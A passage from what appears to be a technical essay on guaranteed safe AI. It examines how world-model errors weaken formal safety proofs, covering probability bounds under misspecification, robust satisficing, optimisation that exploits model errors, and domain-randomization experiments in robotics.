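The 2013 theory applies only after a new outcome has been discovered. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended it to people who suspect that their list of outcomes is incomplete. These people add an outcome meaning "none of the above", and their choices between bets reveal the probability and utility they attach to it. An operator who gives the unknown outcome a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 1,000 units can add 10 units to the expected loss today. This keeps the operator's decisions consistent with one another, but both numbers describe the operator's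 attitude to the unknown, so a regulator would have no reason to accept them as facts about the valve.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem by asking for better world models. They rank the possible approaches by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design.
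- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** Machine learning generates probabilistic causal models. People can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
- **Level 3:** Human experts fully audit the probabilistic causal models.
- **Level 4:** Someone formally verifies that the world models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
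- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A simulator trained on the plant's temperature logs would have no data on the toxin. The test at level 2 would catch the omission only if somebody had already built a model that included the toxin. At level 3, a good toxicologist might ask what else comes out of the pipe. Level 5 avoids the problem because its claims must hold in every possible world, so they can't depend on what lies downstream. This limits it to claims such as "the controller never requests more than half power". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, with stronger models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

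The paper requires the model to include every relevant effect, but for the plant, which effects are relevant depends on how people write the specification. If the specification limits only temperature, the toxin isn't relevant, and a model that omits it still meets the requirement. A specification that forbids harm to people requires the model to include every route from the outlet to a person.

Ammann illustrates overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) with a model that says only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. This is a good answer to the objection that a guarantee requires exact predictions, because a claim can be accurate without being exact, and a guarantee mainly needs accuracy. But in the plant, such a claim about temperature could be true in every shift while the toxin flowed into the river.

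### Sound abstraction

An *abstraction* replaces a detailed model with a coarser one. It is *sound* if the coarse model allows for everything the detailed one can do. More exactly, whenever a detailed state $x$ can change into $x'$, every coarse description of $x$ can change into some coarse description of $x'$. This simplified definition leaves out probabilities, which the definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper includes.

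Suppose the plant has three detailed states:

1. The outlet is cool and there is no toxin.
2. The outlet is warm and there is no toxin.
3. The outlet is warm and the toxin is escaping.

From state 1 the plant can stay there or move to state 2. From state 2 it can return to state 1 or move to state 3, where it stays. The coarse model has only two states, "cool" for state 1 and "warm" for states 2 and 3. To be sound, it must allow a cool plant to stay cool or become warm, and a warm plant to become cool or stay warm. A modeller who had only seen warm plants cool down might leave out staying warm. The model would then be unsound, because it would have no transition corresponding to the change from state 2 to state 3.

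The verifier must also treat a coarse state as harmful if any detailed state it represents is harmful. "Warm" therefore counts as harmful, and the verifier can certify only controllers that keep the plant cool. This is stricter than necessary, since state 2 is harmless and the plant can return from it. But the guarantee covers the toxin, even though the coarse model has no separate state for it.

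This would close the gap if the detailed model were physics itself. The toxin is an arrangement of atoms, so the detailed state space includes it even if nobody has thought of it. Similarly, a sound abstraction of nuclear physics would have had to allow for the lithium-7 reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo left out. The missing dimension becomes an unknown value in a known space. However, somebody still has to define which detailed states are harmful. If nobody marks state 3 as harmful, the verifier will pass a plant that runs warm.

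Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished but argue that its best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the main difficulty to be the immense amount of computation and suggest building the model from modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

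They also concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like, which the laws of physics don't determine. Researchers would have to infer it from data, allowing cautiously for what they don't know. A set that included every physically possible arrangement of a cell would contain some that almost any molecule could damage, so no chemical would pass. Biologists would have to narrow the set, and they might leave something out.

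So far, level 4 is mostly an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the kinds of world model that "remain challenging to construct". According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams in the Safeguarded AI programme aim to define languages in which others could soundly overapproximate many domains. A modeller could use such a language to express uncertainty about a toxin, but would still need some other way to learn that the toxin exists.

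### Whether adequate world models are possible

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. Ammann's post is mainly a reply to two of them, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that any guarantee about the physical world covers only a rough approximation of it. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used formal methods to check that the onboard software was free of design errors but proved nothing about the landing itself.

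Dickson's main biological example is a machine that synthesises DNA. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body over several years to predict exactly what it would do. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's initial condition, and mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

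Ammann replies that exact prediction is unnecessary, because a model that allows for a range of possibilities doesn't need complete data on initial conditions, and a coarse description is often enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beat all the beginners it played and about half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. Ammann acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound, so the example is evidence that coarse models can be useful, not that they can be sound.

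The virus example in Ammann's post is a more direct test. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, researchers would pair every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. They would model each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. If none could, the virus would pass. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as expected of an overapproximation.

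The proposed test would be far easier than simulating a body, and it answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs a complete simulation. But it works only if a virus has to enter human cells to hurt people. A virus that infects only bacteria carries the gene for cholera toxin, and it can make a harmless strain of the cholera bacterium dangerous without entering a human cell. The test could correctly show that this virus does not infect people, but a laboratory would be wrong to conclude that the virus is harmless. An expert would probably think of this case, because biologists have known about it since the 1990s, but nobody can say how many similar cases remain undiscovered.

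Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model of human biology can leave out things scientists have not yet discovered. His example is RNA in the human gut, some of which had only recently been found to assemble itself into rectangular shapes, and scientists had little idea what it did. A biological model written shortly before that discovery would have had no state for this RNA. In his view, a world model also only moves the problem, because its builders must then convince everyone that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

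A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and informative. Another asked how anyone would produce such an overapproximation for human psychology. Ammann partly concedes this. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots.

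Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson misdescribes the proposal, which does not depend on a failure rate of zero because a specification can allow some probability of harm. The objection is correct, but a specification that allows a 1% chance of harm still requires a model of that harm, as does one that allows none.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, suggests a way to avoid the problem for DNA. In a comment on the post, he says he and Max Tegmark never meant a machine to determine which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The proof then needs no model of disease. The board could still be wrong about a sequence, but it could restrict the list to those with a long record of harmless use. But then the machine could not make anything new, which rules out much of what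 people would want an AI system to design.

Ammann also repeats the original paper's reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, which a world model makes explicit. The critics have not refuted this, and explicit assumptions do help an auditor, who can see that the plant's model contains only three temperature bands and ask about chemicals. The contents of a black-box simulator are much harder to inspect. But the model's builders never wrote down "there is no toxin". They assumed it by not thinking of toxins, and making a model explicit does not reveal that kind of assumption.

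Approaches also differ in which omissions they can reveal. A trial run of controller B in the real plant could reveal the toxin, because someone might notice dead fish in the river. A proof about temperature could not, because its result doesn't depend on whether the fish die.

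## What a guarantee is worth when the model may be wrong

If nobody can rule out a hidden toxin or a shared oil tank, the true world may lie outside the uncertainty set, so the proof alone puts no limit on harm. Developers can still get a bound by combining the proof with an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, or of how far it is from the truth. The bound becomes more informative as they learn more about the error.

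### The chance that the argument is unsound

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines scientific reports that give catastrophes a tiny probability, such as one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe occurs.

For a robust guarantee, let $q$ be the probability that the true world is outside the uncertainty set, and $h$ the probability of harm in that case. If the verifier has proved a bound of $\delta$ for every world inside the set, then

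$$P(H) \le (1-q)\,\delta + q\,h .$$

Suppose the verifier certifies a risk of one in a million, the model has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, and harm would then have a probability of 0.01. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 11 in a million. A tighter proof that certified one in a billion would lower the total only to 10 in a million, and so would a proof that harm is impossible. Halving the chance of a wrong model would lower it to 6 in a million.

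Extremely small probability estimates are therefore less informative than they look. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is far larger.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to judge how common serious mistakes are. Biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one study estimated that the retraction rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true error rate is probably higher, since many flawed papers stay in print. These figures are only a rough guide to error rates in world models, which differ a lot from medical papers.

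An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Formal verification mainly helps with the calculations, where mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. But if each of the three parts had a 0.1% chance of failing, a perfect proof checker would cut the total chance of failure only from about 0.3% to 0.2%.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so his range could not allow for it.

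A safety report on another collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, also had a flaw. It put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected upper bound was even smaller, at one in a trillion per year. The case is good evidence that $q$ is not negligible, but it does not suggest that $h$ is large.

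Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about its argument raises the estimate.

### Backing up one guarantee with another

A second argument can limit the harm if the first one fails. Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the LHC had three layers. They first argued that any black holes it produced would quickly decay. If the black holes didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case evidence from cosmic rays would already show that they were harmless. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could destroy the Earth within its natural lifetime.

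Engineers can layer uncertainty sets in the same way. For the two cooling pumps, the set that assumed independent failures gave a bound of 0.0009 on both failing, and the set that constrained only their separate rates gave 0.03. Suppose the engineers are sure of the separate rates but think there is a 5% chance that something links the failures. The larger set then limits $h$, and the total is at most

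$$0.95 \times 0.0009 + 0.05 \times 0.03 \approx 0.0024.$$

In the plant with the contaminated oil, however, both pumps fail in 0.0051 of shifts. The engineers' calculation is still correct, because 0.0024 is an average over all the plants they consider possible, including the many in which nothing links the pumps. Only the bound of 0.03 is sure to hold for this particular plant.

Backup arguments help most if they fail for different reasons. If two proofs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of resting on a wrong model, and their errors are independent, the chance that both models are wrong is one in a million. That chance could be as high as one in a thousand if the teams that built the models tend to leave out the same variable. A second verifier that uses the same world model as the first therefore adds little protection against structural error.

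### Errors at each step

The longer a system runs, the more likely its model is to fail at some point. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the chance of a model error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 0.37 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.999 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

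In the formula, $\varepsilon$ must be an upper limit on the probability that the model fails at a step *given that it was right at every earlier step*. Suppose a plant runs 1,000 shifts between overhauls, and a part missing from the model always breaks in exactly one of them, with every shift equally likely. The model never holds for all 1,000 shifts, because a part that has survived 999 is certain to break in the last one. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, the overall probability of a failure in any given shift, would wrongly give a 0.37 probability that the model holds throughout.

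Structural errors also tend to persist. If the model leaves out a shared oil tank, it does so in every shift. If there is a 0.001 chance of such an omission, and the model is otherwise sound, it has a 0.999 chance of being right for the whole run, whether the run lasts ten shifts or a million. The per-step formula would count the same 0.001 chance again for each shift.

The decomposition into $q$ and $h$ works better here, with both probabilities covering the whole run. Suppose the missing mechanism causes harm in 1% of shifts. The probability of at least one harmful shift in 1,000 is then $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 0.9999, so $h$ is practically 1. The omission still adds at most 0.001 to the total risk.

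That figure may not show the risk of many simultaneous failures when developers deploy many copies of a system. If 1,000 plants each have their own model, and each model has a separate 0.001 chance of error, one plant on average will have a wrong model. If all the plants share one model, the average is still one plant, but there is a 0.001 chance that all 1,000 have the error at once.

### Limits on the error in total variation

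A measure of distance avoids the question of whether a model is simply "right" or "wrong". Suppose that after every history that can occur, the true distribution of the next state is within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from the model's. Then over $n$ steps,

$$|P^*(H) - P_m(H)| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon ,$$

where $P^*(H)$ is the true probability of harm under the policy and $P_m(H)$ the model's.

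To see why, imagine simulating the real system and the model side by side. If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, we can sample from both so that the results agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. So if the two histories have matched so far, the next step matches with at least that probability, and all $n$ steps match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If every step matches, harm occurs in both histories or in neither.

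This argument gives Dalrymple and colleagues' formula an exact meaning. It also covers persistent errors, such as a hidden variable that shifts the probabilities in the same direction at every step. But $\varepsilon$ has to be very small. With 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound adds about $10^{-3}$ to the certified risk. Adding no more than $10^{-6}$ would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most about $10^{-9}$.

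Applying the largest error to every step can be wasteful, because the policy may rarely reach the states where the model is bad. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the distance at step $t$, which may depend on the history, and let $E_m$ be the average over the histories that the model predicts under the policy. The same argument gives

$$P^*(H) \le P_m(H) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} E_m[\varepsilon_t].$$

In the pump example, suppose the nominal model gives each pump an independent failure rate of 0.02. After the first pump fails, the model's prediction for the second is wrong by about 0.24. Using that error for both steps would add 0.48 to the predicted risk. But the first pump fails only 2% of the time in the model, and the other errors are small, so the average version adds about 0.0098. The bound on both pumps failing is then 0.0102, twice the true value. But an engineer who didn't know about the oil wouldn't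 know the 0.24 figure.

### Fear that every model is wrong

Economists have built concern about model error into the rule for choosing between policies. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022), the decision-maker starts with *structured* models, such as competing climate models, which have a few parameters and a substantive motivation. The decision-maker doesn't know which is best and suspects that all are wrong, so they also consider *unstructured* models, which need no such motivation but must be statistically close to a structured one.

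Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived a general rule of this kind from axioms about rational preference. They express it as a utility to maximise. Written as a loss $L$ to minimise, with $U$ as the set of structured models, it gives each policy the score

$$\max_P \Big\{ E_P[L] - \min_{m \in U} c(P, P_m) \Big\}.$$

Here $P$ ranges over all distributions, structured or not, and $c$ measures how far $P$ is from a structured model. A distribution far from every structured model gets a large penalty, so it affects the score only if harm would be much greater under it.

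The most tractable choice is $c = \lambda D(P \,\|\, P_m)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a smaller $\lambda$ means more fear of misspecification. If $\lambda$ is infinite, every distribution outside $U$ is excluded, and the score is the ordinary worst case over $U$. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude *misspecification neutral*. By their definition, a verifier that checks every model in an uncertainty set guards against uncertainty about which one is right, but not against all of them being wrong.

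Hansen and Sargent explain why enlarging $U$ with every distribution within some divergence of it works badly over time. If the modeller then makes the set rectangular, so that the worst case can vary freely from step to step, the set includes many implausible models. A penalty avoids this problem because a distribution is penalised for each step at which it departs from the model.

### A bound that weakens with divergence

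The divergence penalty also leads to a guarantee. For any positive number $\theta$, any distribution $P$ and any model $P_m$,

$$E_P[L] \le \frac{D(P \,\|\, P_m) + \ln E_{P_m}[e^{\theta L}]}{\theta}.$$

This is a form of a result by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. The proof takes the model's distribution, multiplies each probability by $e^{\theta L}$ and rescales the total to 1. The divergence of $P$ from this new distribution is

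$$D(P\,\|\,P_m) - \theta E_P[L] + \ln E_{P_m}[e^{\theta L}].$$

Because a divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the bound. With $\theta = 1/\lambda$, the bound is the policy's score under a single structured model plus $\lambda$ times the divergence.

Now let $L$ be 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model gives harm a probability of 0.01. The bound becomes

$$P(H) \le \frac{D + \ln\!\big(1 + 0.01(e^\theta - 1)\big)}{\theta}.$$

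For $\theta = \ln 100$, this is $(D + \ln 1.99)/\ln 100$, which gives 0.149 at a divergence of 0 and 0.258 at a divergence of 0.5. These are the results for three values of $\theta$, with the exact worst case at each divergence in the last row:

| | $D = 0$ | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1$ | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.517 | No limit |
| $\theta = \ln 10$ | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.906 |
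| $\theta = \ln 100$ | 0.149 | 0.171 | 0.258 | 0.584 |
| Exact worst case | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.222 | 0.581 |

The bound at zero divergence is 0.149, which is 15 times the model's own figure, because the bound is a straight line that has to stay above the exact curve at every distance. A smaller $\theta$ lowers the line's starting point but makes it steeper. An engineer who publishes such a line does not have to commit to a radius, because readers can use their own estimates of the model's accuracy to find the matching limit on harm.

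The method also handles some structural errors well. With $\theta = \ln 14$ and the independent model as the starting point, the probability that both pumps fail is at most $0.0020 + 0.379\,D$. The true world's divergence $D$ is 0.0096, which gives a limit of 0.0056, the same as for the smallest Kullback–Leibler ball that contains the true world.

Divergence suits long runs with a small error at each step. Suppose an event at every step has a probability of 0.5 in the model and 0.5158 in reality. The total variation error is 0.0158 per step, so the bound based on it is useless after 1,000 steps. The divergence is only about 0.0005 per step, which adds up to 0.5 over the same run. If the predicted risk for the whole run is 0.01, the true risk is then at most 0.258.

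However, this bound has the same weakness as the Kullback–Leibler ball. If something can happen that has probability zero under the model, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee places no limit on harm.

Changing the measure of distance does not fully solve this within Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' theory. One of their axioms requires indifference between two options if every structured model gives probability 1 to their having the same outcome. If every structured model gives a valve burst zero probability, two valves that differ only in whether a burst would kill the operator must rank equally. This makes sense for someone who trusts the models about what is impossible, but a safety engineer may not.

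### Robust satisficing

Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed *robust satisficing*, which starts from an acceptable loss instead of a penalty or a radius. As *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes it, the decision-maker sets a target $\tau$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest $k$ such that

$$E_P[L_\pi] \le \tau + k\, d(P, \hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } P,$$

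where $\hat P$ is the nominal distribution and $d$ a distance. The loss may exceed the target if the world differs from the model, but only in proportion to the difference. The target has to be achievable under the nominal distribution, where the distance is zero. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which applies the method to sellers' revenue, calls $k$ the *fragility* and uses Wasserstein distance.

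The pipe in the earlier example has a modelled pressure between 2 and 4 bar and bursts at 9 bar. Probability must move at least 5 bar to get from a modelled pressure to a burst, so the probability of a burst is at most $d/5$. With a target of zero, the fragility is 0.2 per bar. A policy that keeps the modelled pressure below 3 bar has a fragility of 1/6, or about 0.17 per bar. The model predicts no bursts under either policy, but the second tolerates more error. Unlike the divergence bound, this bound allows for an outcome to which the model gives zero probability, provided that someone knows the pipe can burst at 9 bar.

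An ordinary guarantee with a radius of 0.1 bar puts no limit on the probability of a burst if the true distribution is 0.3 bar away. The first policy's satisficing bound still limits that probability to 0.06. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) counts this as an advantage, because the formulation is certain to cover the true distribution. This coverage holds for any distribution over the listed outcomes, but the bound has no definite value until someone supplies the distance to the true distribution.

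Satisficing may not produce new policies. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) proves that, under certain convexity conditions, every satisficing solution also solves an ordinary robust problem for some radius. The practical question is then whether people can choose a target more sensibly than a radius. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports experiments on well-known data sets in which satisficing generally did better than robust optimization when researchers tuned both settings by cross-validation, testing them on held-back data. Such data can't help people choose either setting to guard against a mechanism that has not yet acted.

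For small errors, it may be enough to know how fast a result deteriorates as the error grows. Obłój and Wiesel calculate the rate at which an investor's expected utility falls as the radius of a Wasserstein ball grows from zero. An engineer could report a similar rate for a safety bound. But the rate at zero radius is a poor guide to the effect of large errors, and a missing mechanism may well cause a large error.

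### Numbers that the proof does not supply

Each of these bounds depends on a quantity that no verifier can produce, whether $q$, $h$, $\varepsilon$ or a distance. The same was true of the gain limit in control theory, but engineers can often measure it. A sceptic could say that combining a proved number with a guessed one gives a guess. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent accept that they must go outside their decision theory to choose the penalty's strength.

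The usual defence of estimating $q$ is that leaving it out is also a guess. Someone who takes a certified risk of one in a million at face value has in effect set $q$ to zero, the least plausible value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough estimates from experts.

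Crude numbers can also be used to work out how reliable a safety argument must be. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, $q \times h$ would have to be below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if $q$ were as low as 0.0001, $h$ would have to be below 0.15%. They said that a value this low needed an argument, which the safety report had not provided, though they didn't claim to know $h$ themselves.

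A regulator could do the same for an AI system. Suppose the limit on total risk is 2 in a million, the verifier has certified a risk of 1 in a million, and harm would have a probability of 0.01 if the model were wrong. The developer then has to show that $q$, the probability that the model is wrong, is below about 0.0001. This is at least ten times lower than the range that Ord and colleagues drew from retractions, so the regulator would have good reason to ask for more than a proof.

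Hansen and Sargent quote another check from the statistician I. J. Good, who held that a worst-case decision is reasonable only if the worst-case distribution is reasonable given one's beliefs. In the example with a modelled risk of 0.01, the worst-case distribution has a harm probability of about 0.50 at $\theta = \ln 100$ and 0.09 at $\theta = \ln 10$. An engineer who finds 0.50 absurd but 0.09 believable has a reason to prefer the smaller $\theta$. This check helps in choosing $\theta$, but it relies on the judgement of people who may have missed something.

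Some critics worry that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. An advanced AI system, however, could cause harm in known ways, and leaving it switched off does not carry the same risks.

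### Policies that exploit errors in the model

Using the model to choose a policy creates a further problem, because the search favours policies whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true harm probability of 0.05, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.025 on average. With 10,000 such candidates it will be about 0.011, although the chosen policy's true harm probability will still be 0.05.

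The search can also lead a system into conditions that its designers never checked. In the chemical plant, an optimiser using the temperature model would have picked controller B, which had fewer hot shifts but more toxic releases. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem for specifications, known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, and the same can happen to a world model.

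The average error $E_m[\varepsilon_t]$ therefore depends on both the model and the policy. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.0001 in ordinary states and by 0.5 in one unusual state, which human operators enter once in 10,000 steps. The model's average error per step is 0.00015 under the operators, but 0.05 under a policy that spends a tenth of its time in the unusual state, more than 300 times as large. An accuracy test on the operators' records would not predict the larger error.

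If the true world is inside the uncertainty set, the search doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier checks the chosen policy against every world in the set. The search can weaken it only when the set excludes the true world, and then mainly by raising $h$. In the example with a total risk of 11 in a million, $h$ was 0.01. If the search finds a policy that does badly wherever the model is wrong, $h$ might be 0.5, and the total risk would rise to 501 in a million with no change in the proof.

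A system can fully satisfy a safety specification, so a developer could stop at the first policy that meets the limit instead of searching for the one with the lowest predicted risk. This limits the damage but may not prevent it. With a limit of 0.03 in the example above, about 2% of the candidates would pass, all because of an error in the model.

Choosing policies for low fragility is a better response, since the search then tries to reduce the effect of the model's errors as well as the predicted harm. Developers can also keep the system close to familiar conditions. If a policy takes each action in each state at most $C$ times as often as the operators did, the model's average error under that policy is at most $C$ times its average error under the operators. With $C = 2$, the limit in the last example would be 0.0003 per step. The verifier can check this limit by comparing the model's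 predictions with the operators' records, but the error estimate may be too low if the operators acted on information missing from the records, as they did with the faulty valve.

No value of $C$ is large enough for a state that the operators never entered. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they recommend assuming that it will.

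## Testing and monitoring for structural error

Developers can look for structural error before deployment by testing a policy in conditions that the model leaves out, and during operation by comparing what happens with what the model predicts. Both methods find errors, but only those that affect something people observe, and sometimes only after the harm has happened.

### Training on varied parameters

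Robot builders often train a policy in a simulator before risking a real machine. With *domain randomization*, they change the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, from one training run to the next. They hope a policy that copes with all these simulated worlds will also cope with the real one, including effects the simulator lacks.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward without falling. Each round of training sampled 240 versions of the robot, ran the policy once on each, and learned only from the worst tenth. Policies trained on a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. The policy trained on many masses succeeded almost uniformly at masses from 3 to 9. Learning from the worst tenth of runs instead of the worst half lowered the average score from 3,122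 to 3,063 but raised the 10th percentile from 1,196 to 2,848.

The researchers then tested what they called unmodelled effects. They trained the policy with the torso mass fixed at 6, varying only friction, damping and inertia, and then tested it at other masses. It still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied in training. This is encouraging, but the test changed only another parameter, because the simulator used the same variables and equations throughout.

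OpenAI ran a harder test on a physical robot hand. *Automatic* domain randomization starts with one simulated hand and widens a parameter's range whenever the policy does well at the edge of that range. As *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) explains, the researchers also simulated delays and slack in the motors, and let random neural networks disturb the simulation to stand in for effects they had not modelled. They first had the hand turn a block to a series of target positions, and counted successes in a row up to a maximum of 50. These are the averages over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones:

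| Training | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set manually | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with manual ranges scored slightly higher than the second policy in simulation but did far worse on the real hand. The simulated test used the same manual ranges as the training, so it could not reveal what those ranges had missed.

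The best policy for the Rubik's cube completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained on any of these changes, but the hand still managed several moves each time. Tying fingers together is a structural change because it links joints that moved independently in the simulator. The researchers did not measure how much these changes reduced the hand's performance.

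In 10,000 simulated trials, the failure rate jumped when a joint in the robot hand broke, then fell as the policy, which has a memory, adjusted to the damage. The policy never did as well as it did with an intact hand. Adjusting after a few failures is good enough for a puzzle, but a safety guarantee also has to cover those failures.

### Simulation and reality in recent work

Many recent tests still change only parameters. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a drone that balances a pendulum. One policy trained on fixed parameters, while another trained on masses, inertias and motor response times up to 10% above or below their usual values. Across 1,000 test episodes in which such parameters varied, the first policy scored 440 on average and the second 643. The result supports randomization as a defence against parameter error, but the test did not examine whether randomization helps when the model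 lacks a mechanism.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) states that a policy trained with domain randomization transfers to a real robot only if some setting of the simulator's parameters can reproduce the gap between simulation and reality. Simple motor models can't reproduce, for example, friction that falls as a joint starts to move, or a motor's pull that varies with its position. The paper's method therefore disturbs the joint torques directly. These disturbances resemble unstructured uncertainty in control theory.

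Surveys disagree about how well randomizing a simulator's parameters can compensate for effects it doesn't model. According to *Physical AI*, neither narrow nor broad ranges cover unmodelled contact or execution effects, and automatic randomization still varies only the parameters that someone selected. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) is more favourable, and describes a method that uses real data to choose ranges that compensate for unmodelled effects. The surveys can both be right. Extra friction in a simulator may imitate a missing mechanism well under the conditions in which the data were collected, just as weaker gravity can imitate air resistance in a model of a falling ball, but it may fail under other conditions.

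Real data can also supply what the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* reports that combining simulated data with real demonstrations raised average success on six real robot tasks from 45% to 83%.

Theory offers limited help. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, every proven bound on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomization requires a finite set of actions. Such bounds don't cover most robots, which choose from a continuous range of forces.

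A few benchmarks change structure. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, actions or environment. Some disturbances change a parameter, for example by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Others change the scene, as in one task where a second robot arm obstructs the first. The learning algorithms tested, including ones designed for robustness, often fell short on difficult tasks even with only one kind of disturbance. This finding covers both parameter and structural changes, so it does not measure the effect of structure alone.

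### How data can refute a structure

A *predictive check* compares a pattern in the data with what the model predicts. For example, the engineer fitted a straight line to damage that grows with the square of the load. With 20 evenly spaced measurements, the line is too high at the 15 lowest loads and too low at the 5 highest. If the errors were random noise, 15 errors of one sign and 5 of the other could occur in 15,504 equally likely orders. Only two of those orders separate the signs completely, so the chance of such a split is about 1 in 7,750. The engineer should reject the straight line, although the check does not identify a replacement.

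Data can also provide evidence against a whole credal set. The tester chooses in advance an event whose upper probability, the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, is at most $\alpha$. If the event happens, either the set excludes the true distribution or an event with probability at most $\alpha$ has occurred.

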